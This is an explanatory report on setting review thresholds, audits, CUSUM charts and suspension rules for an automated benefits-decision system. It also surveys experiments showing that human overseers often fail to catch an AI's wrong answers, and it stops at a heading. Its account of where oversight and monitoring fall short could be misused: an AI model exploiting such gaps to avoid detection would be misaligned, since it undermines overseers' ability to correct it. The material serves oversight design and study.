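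A threshold that suits one group of cases may also be wrong for another with a different base rate. Swets and colleagues describe HIV blood tests whose manufacturers chose thresholds for screening donated blood. The thresholds stayed the same when the tests were later used to diagnose people. Estimated infection rates ranged from 30 per 100,000 among low-risk blood donors to 45,000 per 100,000 among visitors to methadone clinics. If each kind of error did the same harm in every group, the best ratio of curve heights would have ranged from about 3,000 for the donors to almost 1 for the clinic visitors. The effect would be smaller for the agency, whose best threshold would fall from 60 to about 56 if its error rate doubled to 4%.

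Real scores rarely follow such tidy curves. An agency that has a calibrated probability of error for each decision doesn't need the curves and can flag every decision above 2%. Otherwise, it has to estimate the curves from past decisions that experienced staff have checked, including some with low scores.

### When there are too few operators

At ten minutes each, 1,723 reviews take about 287 hours a week, the working time of seven people. Suppose the agency has staff for only about 800 reviews a week. The threshold then has to rise to 65, which flags 793 decisions, including 138 of the 200 errors. Nobody reviews the cleaner's refusal, because its score of 62 is now below the threshold.

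The staffing decision also puts a price on errors. At a score of 65, x is 1.5 and the odds of an error are about 0.055, a probability of 5.3%. It makes sense to stop reviewing at that point only if C / L is 5.3%, which makes an uncorrected error worth about 19 units. The agency has said that such an error costs 50, but it is acting as if it cost 19. (If operators catch only 70% of flagged errors, the implied price is about 27.)

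A manager could reply that operators' time is scarce and that a review costs more than 1 unit. The threshold alone can't show whether this is true, because it depends only on the ratio of the two costs. The threshold is the same if an error costs 19 units and a review costs 1, or if an error costs 50 and a review costs about 2.6. But the agency can check the manager's claim against its budget. The 930 decisions between 60 and 65 contain 30 errors, so operators would have to read about 31 files for each error they find. If an uncorrected error costs 50 units and the agency can hire at the normal rate, the extra reviews would save about 570 units a week.

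If it can't hire, a better metric may help more than a different threshold. Suppose adding the comparison between wage records and bank statements raised the average score of wrong decisions from 70 to 75 and changed nothing else. With a threshold just above 65, about 800 reviews would then cover 167 errors, almost as many errors as 1,723 reviews cover with the old score.

### How false alarms change what operators do

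The agency's nominal loss from a false alarm is one unit, but the actual loss is larger if the false alarm makes operators take the next flag less seriously.

Designers often set alarm thresholds very low, accepting many false alarms to avoid misses. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* calls this the fail-safe approach and finds it in almost all safety-related workplaces. Most of the resulting alarms are false, and operators who keep meeting them may respond more slowly or less often, which psychologists call the "cry wolf" effect. Aviation has had particular trouble with it. Swets and colleagues report that US officials asked whether one true alarm in 20 was enough to keep pilots responding quickly, and that the aviation authority once ordered a shutdown of collision-warning devices on airliners because they distracted pilots and controllers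 so badly.

Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* distinguishes two ways an operator can respond to an alarm system, compliance and reliance. *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, by Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, defines compliance as the tendency to act when an alert calls for it, and reliance as the tendency not to act when there is no alert. In the agency, an operator with low compliance closes flagged files after a glance, while one with low reliance keeps opening unflagged files to look for problems that the score did not flag.

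In principle, false alarms should reduce compliance because they make a flag less informative, and misses should reduce reliance because they make the absence of a flag less reassuring. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students, who tracked a moving target with a joystick while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. The gauge showed a failure in half of the 80 test trials. One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. A third group's alarm caught all 40 failures but also sounded in 32 of the 40 trials without a failure. The last group's alarm never sounded falsely, but it missed 32 of the 40 failures.

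| Alarm | Students' sensitivity to failures (d′) | Average response time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.03 | 0.82 seconds |
| Perfect | 3.20 | 0.42 seconds |
| Many false alarms | 2.04 | 1.91 seconds |
| Many misses | 2.61 | 0.88 seconds |

Students whose alarm often sounded falsely did worse than students with no alarm. They agreed with 93% of the true alarms and wrongly accepted 35% of the false ones. They took longer to respond to true alarms, apparently because they were checking the gauge first. They also tracked worse than students with the perfect alarm, even while their own alarm was silent, although silence always meant the gauge was fine. False alarms therefore reduced reliance as well as compliance. Misses affected reliance but had no detectable effect on compliance.

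The experiment is a reason to count false alarms as more than wasted time, but the agency can't use it to set its own figure. Each group had only eight students, and one student was excluded. The students had seconds to respond while doing another task, whereas a benefits operator can read a file at her own pace. The alarm with many false alarms was still right 56% of the time it sounded, far more often than the agency's flags. The study also compared equal numbers of misses and false alarms, which the agency doesn't consider equally serious.

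Results from other experiments are less consistent. Botzer, Meyer and colleagues report in *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions* that operators studied by Getty and colleagues responded more slowly and less often when precision was low. But in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants ignored warnings whether the system was more reliable or less. The same paper cites driving simulator studies in which compliance was similar at different false-alarm rates. People can also comply too much. In an earlier experiment by Meyer, reported in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, students partly adjusted to how informative a warning was but kept responding to worthless warnings until the end.

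The agency can find out how much this matters by measuring what share of flagged errors its operators catch at different thresholds. Suppose they catch all 138 errors flagged at a threshold of 65. A threshold of 60 flags 168 errors, but if the extra false alarms cut the share they catch to below 82%, they will correct fewer than 138 errors while doing more than twice as many reviews.

High reliance is harder to notice because 99.3% of unflagged decisions are correct at a threshold of 65. An operator who accepts them all will miss the 62 errors among them, so the agency needs to audit unflagged decisions separately.

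### One cut-off or graded bands

A single cut-off exaggerates the difference between decisions on either side of it. A cut-off of 60 flags the cleaner's refusal, which has about a 3% chance of being wrong, but not the one that scored 58, which has about a 1.4% chance. An operator who sees only the flags has to go by the averages, 10% for flagged decisions and 0.4% for unflagged ones. She would think the cleaner's refusal about 25 times as likely to be wrong as the other, when it is only about twice as likely.

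An ideal operator uses a flag as evidence. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) shows that her best strategy is to have two criteria, requiring less evidence to conclude that something is wrong when the system has raised a flag than when it hasn't. This works on average, but near the cut-off a plain flag leads her to move her criterion too far.

Graded bands use several cut-offs instead of one, and each band gets its own kind of review. Swets and colleagues describe how US law schools use them in admissions. Each school presumes it will admit applicants who score above one cut-off and reject those who score below a lower one. A committee reads the applications in between more closely, and unusual facts in a file can still overturn either presumption.

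The agency could use bands to spread its limited reviewing time. With a single threshold of 65, its operators spend ten minutes on each of 793 files a week, or about 132 hours. The bands below take the same total time.

| Score | Decisions | Wrong | Share wrong | Time per file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 or more | 323 | 100 | 31% | 10 minutes |
| 65 to 70 | 470 | 38 | 8% | 5 minutes |
| 60 to 65 | 930 | 30 | 3% | 2.5 minutes |
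| Below 60 | 8,277 | 32 | 0.4% | No routine review |

Bands improve on the single cut-off only if short reviews catch enough errors. Suppose a full review catches every error, a five-minute review catches 80%, and a two-and-a-half-minute review catches half. The bands then lead to about 146 corrections, compared with 138 for the single cut-off. If the shorter reviews catch only 60% and 25%, the bands lead to about 130, which is worse than the single cut-off. The agency should time some trial reviews before it adopts bands. It should also give short reviews a specific task, such as comparing a wage record with a bank statement, because an operator can't assess a whole file in two and a half minutes.

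Bands have other drawbacks. Each boundary needs its own justification, and decisions on either side still get different treatment. Labels can also mislead. If the agency called the top band "high risk", operators might expect most decisions in it to be wrong, when 69% are correct.

### Whether anyone can price an error

Many people will object that nobody can say how much harm a wrong refusal does. It may lead to unpaid rent, weeks of anxiety or a family's lasting distrust of the agency, and none of these has a natural equivalent in minutes of an operator's time.

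Any threshold the agency picks implies a value for avoiding an uncorrected error, even if the agency never states one. If a review counts as 1 unit and operators catch every flagged error, a threshold of 55 implies a value of about 134 units, 65 implies 19, and 70 implies about 8. A rule that sends every decision with more than a 5% chance of error to a person implies a value of 20. *Misses vs. False Alarms in High-Stakes Decisions* (Herzog, 2016) describes the same situation in health care, where decision makers trade misses against false alarms, knowingly or not, and are often unaware of the ratio of benefits to harms that their choices imply.

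The agency also doesn't need to measure losses in money. Elkan notes that a loss can be wasted time or the severity of an illness, and Swets and colleagues suggest estimating the ratio of losses directly when the separate losses are unknown. Managers can ask how many files an operator should be willing to read to find one wrong refusal. If some answer 20 and others 100, the best threshold is about 65 for the first group, which produces about 830 flags a week, and about 56 for the second, which produces about 2,700. These figures don't settle the disagreement, but managers can use them to see how each answer would affect staffing and claimants.

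The costs in the ratio need a consistent baseline. Elkan criticises a dataset on loan applicants that assigns a cost of 0 to refusing someone who would have defaulted and 1 to refusing someone who would have repaid. The bank lends nothing in either case, so its cash flow is the same and the two costs should be equal. The agency would make a similar mistake if it counted the back payment after a successful appeal as a cost of the error, because it owed the claimant that money from the start.

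The objection is more convincing against a single price for every claim. A claimant with savings may manage for a month without benefit, but one without savings may lose their home. The agency can address this by setting separate thresholds for different kinds of decision. It should also avoid assuming that an implied price reflects what managers intended. Managers who budgeted for 800 reviews may never have considered what price to put on an error, so the 19 units describe the effect of their budget, not what they believe.

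Leaving the ratio to each operator's intuition is unlikely to work better. Botzer and colleagues had 72 students set their own alarm thresholds in a simulated factory, where they decided whether to make or discard each product. In some batches the penalty was 120 points for a missed fault and 50 for a false alarm, and in others the penalties were reversed. When the penalties switched, the best threshold moved by about 1.7 units on the experiment's scale, but the students moved theirs by less than 0.5. Students who could see the chance of a fault with and without an alarm lost an average of 8.67 points per product, compared with 11.75 for those who couldn't. They still adjusted mainly to how common faults were and gave too little weight to the penalties.

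A written threshold also gives people outside the agency something to dispute. Swets and colleagues found that the US Social Security Administration's effective threshold for awarding disability claims changed dramatically between the first decision and the appeal. About two thirds of appealed refusals ended in an award. This may be partly because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. But the first stage relied on a series of judgement calls, such as whether an impairment was severe, with no overall score. Swets and colleagues argue that with such a score, officials could discuss precisely where to set the threshold for an award and test the effect of moving it.

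## Setting thresholds for pausing or stopping the whole system

With a threshold of 65, the agency's operators read 793 flagged files a week. The other 9,207 decisions take effect without review, and 62 of them are wrong. If the system deteriorates, the operators may not notice, because the extra errors can be in files they never read.

Suppose a large payroll company changes the format of its wage files, and the system starts counting some holiday pay twice. This fault doesn't affect the risk score, so an extra 62 wrong refusals a week score below 65. Operators still receive 793 flags and find 138 errors, as before, but unflagged errors have doubled to 124, raising the overall error rate from 2% to about 2.6%.

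The number of errors found in flagged cases can even fall when the system hasn't improved. If the score became worse at ranking decisions, 62 of the errors it used to flag each week might fall below the threshold. Operators would then find 76 errors a week instead of 138, and a manager could conclude that the system had improved. It would still be making 200 errors a week, and the agency would be correcting far fewer of them.

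### Random audits of unflagged decisions

To find out what happens below the threshold, the agency has to check a sample of unflagged decisions. Suppose it draws 400 a week and has experienced staff decide each claim from scratch. At ten minutes each, this takes about 67 hours a week, less than the working time of two full-time employees. The sample has to be random because auditors who picked doubtful-looking files would find more errors but couldn't estimate how many the rest contain.

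About 0.67% of unflagged decisions are wrong, so the audit should find 2.7 errors a week on average. Chance will produce one error in some weeks and five in others. The agency therefore needs a control limit, a value beyond which it stops attributing the result to chance. By convention the limit is three standard deviations above the average, so the alarm would sound at eight or more errors. It would sound falsely about once in three years, but if the error rate among unflagged decisions doubled, it would sound in only 18% of weeks.

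The agency accepts more false alarms and sets the alarm at seven. Seven or more errors will turn up by chance in about 2% of weeks, or roughly once a year. If the error rate doubled, the audit would find 5.4 errors on average and reach seven in only about 30% of weeks. Detection would take 3.4 weeks on average, by which time the agency would have made about 210 extra wrong decisions. A larger sample shortens the delay:

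| Weekly audit | Staff time | Alarm at | False alarms | Chance of catching a doubling each week | Average time to detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 67 hours | 7 errors | 2% of weeks | 30% | 3.4 weeks |
| 1,000 | 167 hours | 13 errors | 2% of weeks | 59% | 1.7 weeks |
| 2,000 | 333 hours | 22 errors | 2% of weeks | 85% | 1.2 weeks |

Auditing 1,000 decisions a week instead of 400 is worth the money only if the error rate doubles about once every three months or more often. The extra audits cost 600 units a week at the earlier price of one unit per review, but they also find about four errors, worth 200 units, so the net cost is about 400 units a week. Each time the error rate doubles, faster detection prevents about 105 wrong decisions, worth some 5,250 units. If doublings are less frequent, the agency does better to audit 400 a week and draw a large extra sample when something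 looks wrong.

These figures assume that the audit finds every error in the files it covers. If auditors found only 70% of those errors, an alarm at seven would catch a doubling in about 9% of weeks. The agency can estimate the share of errors that auditors miss by giving some files to two auditors separately and comparing their answers.

A random sample can also miss problems that affect small groups. Only about 16 of the 400 files would come from self-employed claimants, too few to show that the system had become worse at deciding their claims, so they need a separate sample. Some real benefits agencies have not made such checks. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the city of Rotterdam said it had never run code designed to test whether its fraud model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups. France's social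 security agency, CNAF, confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias. Testing before launch does not replace these checks. Amsterdam corrected its fraud model when early tests showed ethnic bias, but according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, the model was still biased when the city piloted it on real cases.

### Cumulative sums

A weekly limit uses only the latest week's count. If the audit found five errors, then six, then five, the alarm at seven would not sound. Yet with an average of 2.7 errors a week, the chance of three consecutive weeks with five or more is only about 1 in 400.

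A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, keeps this evidence by carrying part of each result forward. Every week the agency takes the number of errors found, subtracts a reference value k, and adds the result to a running total that never drops below zero:

total this week = max(0, total last week + errors found − k)

The reference value lies between the normal average and the average the agency wants to detect. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter on quality control, calculates it for counts by dividing the difference between the two averages by the natural logarithm of their ratio. For the agency that gives (5.4 − 2.7) / ln 2, or about 3.9, which it rounds to 4. In a normal week the audit finds fewer than four errors, so the total tends to return to zero. After a doubling it tends to climb. Suppose the agency sets the alarm at a total of 4:

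| Week | Errors found | Errors minus 4 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 4 (alarm) |

With an audit of 400, the CUSUM chart detects a doubling in about 3.3 weeks on average, hardly faster than the weekly limit. Its main advantage is fewer false alarms, about one every 75 weeks instead of one every 49. The gain in speed is larger when an organisation can tolerate very few false alarms. In one of the chapter's examples, the normal average is four faults per sample, and both methods give a false alarm less than once in 350 samples. When the average rises to six, a fixed limit takes about 23 samples to detect the change and the CUSUM takes about ten. When it jumps to ten, the fixed limit is slightly faster, at 2.4 samples against 2.6. Quality controllers often run both for this reason, although this produces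 more false alarms than either would alone.

The agency can only estimate the normal number of errors from earlier audits. Ten weeks of audits would contain about 27 errors, so the estimate could easily be a fifth too high or too low. If it is too low, the alarm will sound too often, and staff will look for causes that don't exist. According to the chapter, they may then adjust a process that was working, which the statistician W. Edwards Deming called "tampering", and make its results more variable. The agency might, for example, retrain a sound system because errors were high by chance one month.

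### Signs of drift

Drift is a change over time in a system's inputs or behaviour that alters its error rate. Causes include the payroll company's new file format and a change in the law that the system doesn't take into account. Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, reviewed 136 papers on the subject and call such problems common in systems in use.

Audits detect drift slowly because someone has to work out the right answer for each claim. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) explains that organisations often lack the right answers once a model is in use, so they can't easily calculate its performance. The agency could instead watch quantities it knows immediately, such as the share of claims refused or the average wage in the employers' records. If refusals rose from 20% on Monday to 30%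 on Tuesday, an analyst could investigate the same day.

Inputs can also change without causing harm. More students may claim in September, and the system may decide their claims as accurately as anyone else's. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) proposes a monitor, based on disagreement between models, that is designed to react to harmful changes and ignore harmless ones. It worked on medical and image data, but the number of harmful changes it caught varied noticeably between runs, and its statistical guarantees depend on certain assumptions. An agency shouldn't suspend a system on such a signal alone, but it can use the signal to decide when to audit more decisions.

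CUSUM charts can also detect drift. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review, describes a study that used one to track changes in data from two collections of COVID-19 audio recordings. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (2025) applies the method to calibration, using a chart that crosses its limits when a model's predicted probabilities stop matching outcomes. The agency could check its risk score in the same way. Decisions that score between 60 and 65 should be wrong about 3% of the time. If a run of audits found that 6% were wrong, the agency's reason for setting the threshold at 65 would no longer hold.

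### From investigation to withdrawal

An alarm means something may be wrong, but shutting down the system at once would often be an overreaction. Deciding all 10,000 claims by hand would cost 10,000 units a week. Running the system costs 793 units a week for reviews, plus 50 for every error the operators don't see. The two costs are equal at about 184 unseen errors a week, which is 2% of unflagged decisions and roughly three times the normal 62. If staff got 1% of claims wrong when deciding by hand, the break-even point would rise to about 284.

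Below that point the agency can take smaller steps. This invented plan uses an extra audit of 2,000 unflagged decisions to find out how serious the problem is:

| Stage | Threshold | Who has authority | Condition for returning to normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigate | Seven errors in a weekly audit, a running total of 4, or a sharp change in inputs | Analyst | The extra audit finds 21 errors or fewer |
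| Restrict: staff decide the affected claims | The extra audit finds 22 to 39 errors, or the errors cluster in one kind of claim | Head of claims | The provider has fixed the cause, and a new audit of those claims finds a normal error rate |
| Suspend: staff decide all claims | The extra audit finds 40 errors or more, or a fault threatens many housing payments | Head of claims, or the duty manager at night and weekends | A corrected version passes an audit of 2,000 decisions before any of them take effect |
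| Withdraw | A second suspension for the same cause, or no fix within three months | Director | None; any replacement needs a new approval |

The agency does not have to go through the stages in order. If an operator discovers that the system is applying last year's income limit, the fault affects every claim near the limit, and the agency does not need a sample of 2,000 to confirm it. The operator should be able to hold the refusals until a manager has looked at them. Stopping the system should require less authority than restarting it, because an unnecessary pause of a few hours is easy to recover from.

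Gaube and colleagues divide authority similarly in their example of a hospital that uses AI to read scans. A radiologist overrides single results, and a clinical safety officer reviews emerging patterns. A governance committee can limit the system to certain patient groups, and the clinical lead can suspend it for the affected conditions and report the problem to the vendor.

Suspending the system also requires a fallback, because the agency doesn't have the 42 people it would need to decide every claim by hand. Without a plan, claimants would wait weeks for money, and managers might hesitate to act on the alarm for that reason. The agency could return to the previous version of the system, decide claims from people without savings first, and keep paying existing claimants in the meantime. It also has to reopen the decisions made since the fault began, because fixing the system doesn't reverse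 earlier wrongful refusals.

In the EU, the agency will not be able to decide when to suspend a high-risk system by cost alone. Article 26(5) of the AI Act requires deployers to monitor a system on the basis of the provider's instructions. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers that "have reason to consider" that using the system as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must suspend its use and, without undue delay, inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority. If they identify a serious incident, they must immediately inform the provider first, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. Like the Act's other high-risk duties, these apply to benefits systems from December 2027.

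The paragraph contains no number, and "reason to consider" is a lower standard than proof. An agency with good evidence of wrongful refusals after 25 errors would struggle to justify waiting for 40. Restricting the system to some claims may not be enough either, since the paragraph refers to suspending its use, not to partial measures. The agency should therefore treat its own figure as the latest point for stopping the system, and have its compliance officer consider the legal duty as soon as an investigation opens. Article 26 also requires deployers to keep the system's logs for at least six months, which would help the agency work out when a fault began.

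### Why thresholds come before results

Suppose the audit finds eight errors in a week when the agency already has a backlog. The head of claims reviews them, decides that two were borderline and attributes a third to an unusual employer. That leaves five, too few to trigger the alarm. Each correction may be reasonable, but nobody looked for borderline cases in the week when the audit found three errors. If the agency re-examines only the bad weeks, it will have fewer false alarms but will also be less likely to notice a real decline.

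The agency can avoid this by writing down the sample size, the definition of an error and the alarm value before the first audit. Auditors should record each judgement before they learn the week's total. These rules also protect against a hasty shutdown after one widely reported mistake, because managers can check the audits for anything unusual.

Thresholds will still need to change as the agency learns more. The head of claims shouldn't be able to loosen them alone, because she is responsible for the backlog that a suspension would create. A sensible rule would have the analyst propose a change and the compliance officer approve it, with a written reason and a calculation of when the new threshold would have triggered an alarm in past weeks. The new value would apply from the next audit and never to an alarm that has already sounded. In an emergency, either the analyst or the compliance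 officer could tighten a threshold immediately and justify it afterwards.

### Updates and new settings

The agency needs to recheck its thresholds after every update because it calculated them from the old version's behaviour. If an update lowers all risk scores by five points and changes nothing else, the system makes the same 200 errors, but a threshold of 65 now flags only the cases that 70 flagged before. Flags fall from 793 to 323, and the errors that operators never see rise from 62 to 100. The audit's alarm values are also out of date because they are based on 62 unseen errors.

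Moving a system to a new place can have a similar effect. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's mammography system on 115,973 past mammograms from five services of Britain's National Health Service. The system found more cancers than the first human reader. The researchers then ran it on 9,266 new cases at 12 sites, without letting it influence care, and found that the new data differed enough from the old that they had to recalibrate the threshold.

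Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, discovered a decline only after it had affected customers. In the spring of 2026, users complained that Claude Code, its tool for writing software, had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes:

- On 4 March the company reduced how long the models reasoned by default, to make answers faster. It reversed the change on 7 April.
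- On 26 March it introduced a bug that made the tool keep discarding the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. It fixed the bug on 10 April.
- On 16 April it added an instruction to keep answers short, which made the code worse. It removed the instruction on 20 April.

Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first it couldn't distinguish the complaints from the normal variation in user feedback. Its staff didn't initially reproduce the problems through their use of the tool or through evaluations. Each change affected different users at different times, so the overall decline looked broad and inconsistent. The bug had also passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test, partly because it appeared only in sessions that had been idle. The short-answer instruction had shown no sign of harm in weeks of testing, but when a broader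 set of evaluations was run later, one of them showed a 3% drop.

The 4 March change was a different kind of failure. Anthropic's tests had shown slightly lower intelligence at the new setting, and the company judged the extra speed to be worth it, but users disagreed. Setting a limit on acceptable losses before the test would at least have forced the company to say how much quality it was willing to give up.

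This is Anthropic's own account, and it omits how many users were affected and how much worse their results were, so outsiders can't calculate whether random audits would have caught the decline sooner. The company defended its openness in a statement to Fortune (2026), saying it had documented the causes in full. The episode was the second of its kind in under a year. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three infrastructure bugs that degraded Claude's answers between August and early September 2025. In that case too, users were reporting problems from early August.

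Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's standing instructions and to have more of its staff use the same version as the public. Changes that might reduce quality will reach users gradually, after a waiting period in which problems can appear. The agency could do the same by giving a new version 1,000 claims a week at first and auditing those heavily before giving it the rest.

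It can also make its CUSUM more sensitive after an update or suspension. The textbook chapter recommends starting the running total at half the alarm value, here 2 instead of 0. If the fault remains and the error rate is still double, the alarm will sound after about 2.4 weeks on average instead of 3.3. If the repair worked, the total will usually fall back to zero, and the expected wait for a false alarm shortens only from about 75 weeks to about 69.

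## What experiments show about operators who see scores, flags and recommendations

The agency can use audits to find out whether its system has changed. Whether its operators judge the flagged files well is a separate matter, and it depends partly on what they see on their screens. Suppose the system refuses a claim and the refusal scores 67. With a threshold of 65, the agency could show the operator any of five things:

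| Item | On the screen | What the operator can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| The system's answer | "Refused" | What the system decided |
| Confidence or risk score | 67 | How doubtful this decision is compared with others |
| Flag | "Review" | The score reached the threshold |
| Threshold | 65 | How close the decision came to escaping review |
| Base rate | 2% of all decisions are wrong, and 17% of flagged ones | How often decisions like this one turn out to be wrong |

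Most of the experiments relevant to the agency's choice showed people an answer, often with a confidence score or an explanation, so their results apply only indirectly to thresholds.

### When following wrong advice is a bias

Doing worse when a system is wrong doesn't by itself prove that people are biased toward relying on it, though researchers often use this as a test for over-reliance. Someone who is right 75% of the time can sensibly accept most advice from a system that is right 88% of the time, even though she will accept some wrong answers as a result.

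Separating the explanations takes a more elaborate design. Researchers can test for anchoring by showing people a number that they know is random. People have no reason to defer to such a number, so if their estimates still move toward it, the cause is anchoring. To test for confirmation bias, researchers need to know what evidence people looked for and how they weighed it, and they need a comparison group that searches the same material without having seen the system's answer.

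### Experiments that show the system's answer

In an early clinical study by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were about 82% and 46%. Wrong suggestions made even experts less accurate. But the first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the rest, so the study can't distinguish sensible deference from anchoring or confirmation bias.

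Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, studied people who know less than the system they are checking. They started from Bowman and colleagues' (2022) influential finding that people who could talk to a language model answered difficult questions better than either people or the model did alone. This suggested that non-experts could oversee a more capable system by questioning it.

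Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts and found a less encouraging explanation. On MMLU, a test of factual knowledge, people sent the model an average of 4.5 messages on questions they got right and 5.6 on questions they got wrong, and they did best when they sent none. This fits a strategy of answering when they know the answer and otherwise accepting the model's. The strategy can do better than either the person or the model alone as long as people know some things the model doesn't, but it involves no real checking of the model's answers, and its advantage shrinks as models improve.

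The transcripts can't prove that people used this strategy, because harder questions could have caused both longer conversations and more mistakes. The pattern also didn't appear in a second task, in which people had five minutes to answer questions about long stories. They couldn't read a whole story in that time, so they would rarely have known the answer themselves.

Recchia and colleagues ran two experiments of their own. In the first, 192 people answered hard two-choice questions after talking to GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. They got 69% right, significantly less than the model's 75%. People who also saw the model's arguments for both answers got 73%, which was not significantly different from the model alone.

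The main experiment gave people much more time. In it, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language. For each question, they first estimated the probability of each possible answer. They then saw GPT-4's answer, knowing that it was usually but not always right, and revised their estimates. After about 20 minutes of online research, they gave their final probabilities. Half of them also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

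GPT-4 answered 36 of the 48 questions correctly, or 75%. Participants got 74% right without the research questions and 73% with them, so after about 16 hours of research each, they did no better on average than if they had accepted every answer. The research questions may partly explain this. For the 12 answers GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of its research questions were likely to lead a non-expert toward the right answer. Participants who received the research questions gained less confidence in GPT-4's correct answers than those who didn't, but just as much in its wrong ones.

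The most worrying result is that participants became more confident in those 12 wrong answers from GPT-4 after researching them. They commonly explained that they had found nothing to contradict the answer.

For a single participant, this can be good reasoning. Suppose research would expose 30% of wrong answers and never cast doubt on a correct one. A participant who starts out 75% confident in an answer and finds no contradiction should become 81% confident. But confidence should drop to zero among those who find a contradiction, so average confidence in the wrong answers should fall to about 57%. In the experiment, it rose, which suggests that participants gave weak or misleading evidence too much weight.

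Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise to confirmation bias, which is plausible, but their experiment can't confirm it because everyone saw GPT-4's answer before searching. If the websites were misleading, people who had never seen the answer might have made the same mistakes. Deference alone doesn't explain the rise well, since someone who simply trusted GPT-4 had no reason to trust it more after the search. The experiment can't isolate anchoring either. Participants' first estimates barely favoured the right answer on average, so moving a long way toward GPT-4's was reasonable.

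The paper concludes that an oversight method should have to outperform simply showing people the system's answer. Researchers should also test it on hard questions and with people who already expect the system to be right. Recchia and colleagues accept that expert judges or stronger methods might produce better results. The extended version, *Confirmation bias* (2025), recommends testing whether extra time helps or harms people whose initial belief is wrong. This matters to the agency because managers who find poor reviews may give operators more time with each file.

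Seeing an answer can also make people less willing to admit that they don't know. IBM's *Why wrong AI advice makes people more certain* describes a preprint, not yet peer reviewed, in which people answered questions about visual details in films. In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while those who could consult it declined 6%. Across the experiments, the share of correct answers was 27.5% without AI and 9.2% with it.

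The researchers chose questions that the model almost always got wrong, so these figures don't measure how often AI advice misleads people in ordinary use. We also can't tell from the design whether people were biased or were following a source that usually deserves trust. But the fall in "don't know" answers matters for oversight, because an operator who is unsure about a wage record should ask the employer for a corrected one, and she is less likely to ask if the answer on her screen has removed her doubt.

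### Evidence, ratings and confidence

Researchers at Google DeepMind tested whether people do better with an AI system's conclusion or with the material behind it. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge whether sentences written by Gemini, Google's language model, were accurate. An AI fact-checker rated the same sentences by searching the web, selecting quotations and reasoning about each claim. It did this 50 times per sentence, and its confidence was the share of usable runs that gave the most common rating.

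Across all 1,918 sentences, the fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time and individual people 75.1%. But its confidence was 62% or lower for 280 sentences, and on those it was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for a majority vote of several people. Using the majority vote for those 280 sentences and the fact-checker's ratings for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

Like the agency's threshold, the 62% cut-off sent doubtful cases to people. The researchers didn't test what happens when people see the cut-off. They also chose a cut-off that gave one of the best results on these same sentences, so the improvement may be smaller on new ones.

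They then gave nine groups different parts of the fact-checker's output and a tenth group no help. The table shows how some of the displays compared with no help on the 280 difficult sentences. "No clear change" means the difference was not statistically significant.

| Display | When the fact-checker was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results | No clear change | No clear change |
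| Search results and selected quotations | Better (79.3% against 71.3%) | No clear change (64.0% against 61.5%) |
| Rating | Better | No clear change |
| Rating and confidence | Better | Worse |
| Quotations, reasoning and ratings | Better (86%) | Worse |
| The same, with confidence | Better (84%) | Worse |
| Two opposing arguments with ratings | No clear change | No clear change |

Only the search results with selected quotations significantly improved accuracy across all 280 sentences. The fuller displays helped more when the fact-checker was right, but not when it was wrong. A rating by itself also helped when it was right. When it was wrong, people who saw it did somewhat worse, but that drop was not statistically significant.

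People who saw a wrong rating with its confidence score did significantly worse than people with no help, even though the score was low. Confidence was 62% or lower for every sentence in this set, and the display labelled even 65% as "low". An agency therefore can't assume that showing a low score next to a doubtful answer will make operators discount it.

Participants saw the display before they made any judgement of their own, so the experiment can't separate anchoring from confirmation bias. It suggests that the harm came from the fact-checker's conclusions rather than the evidence it selected. Deferring to the fact-checker was a poor strategy on these sentences, because people without help were more accurate than it was. Participants may not have known that, however, so some could have deferred because they believed it was more accurate than they were.

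The benefit of showing evidence disappeared as people gained experience. In a later round, participants without help were right on 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1%. The quotations no longer improved accuracy on the difficult sentences, and the full display with ratings and confidence reduced it. An agency that tests a display on new operators should test it again once they know the work.

The right display also can't help much where people have little to add. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) combined human and AI judgements on several kinds of task and gained only 0.4 percentage points over the AI alone. The AI was wrong and the humans were right on just 8.9% of the items, so even a perfect rule for choosing between them could have gained no more than 8.9 points. To gain more, a display would have to help people find errors they would miss on their own.

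### Explanations that persuade

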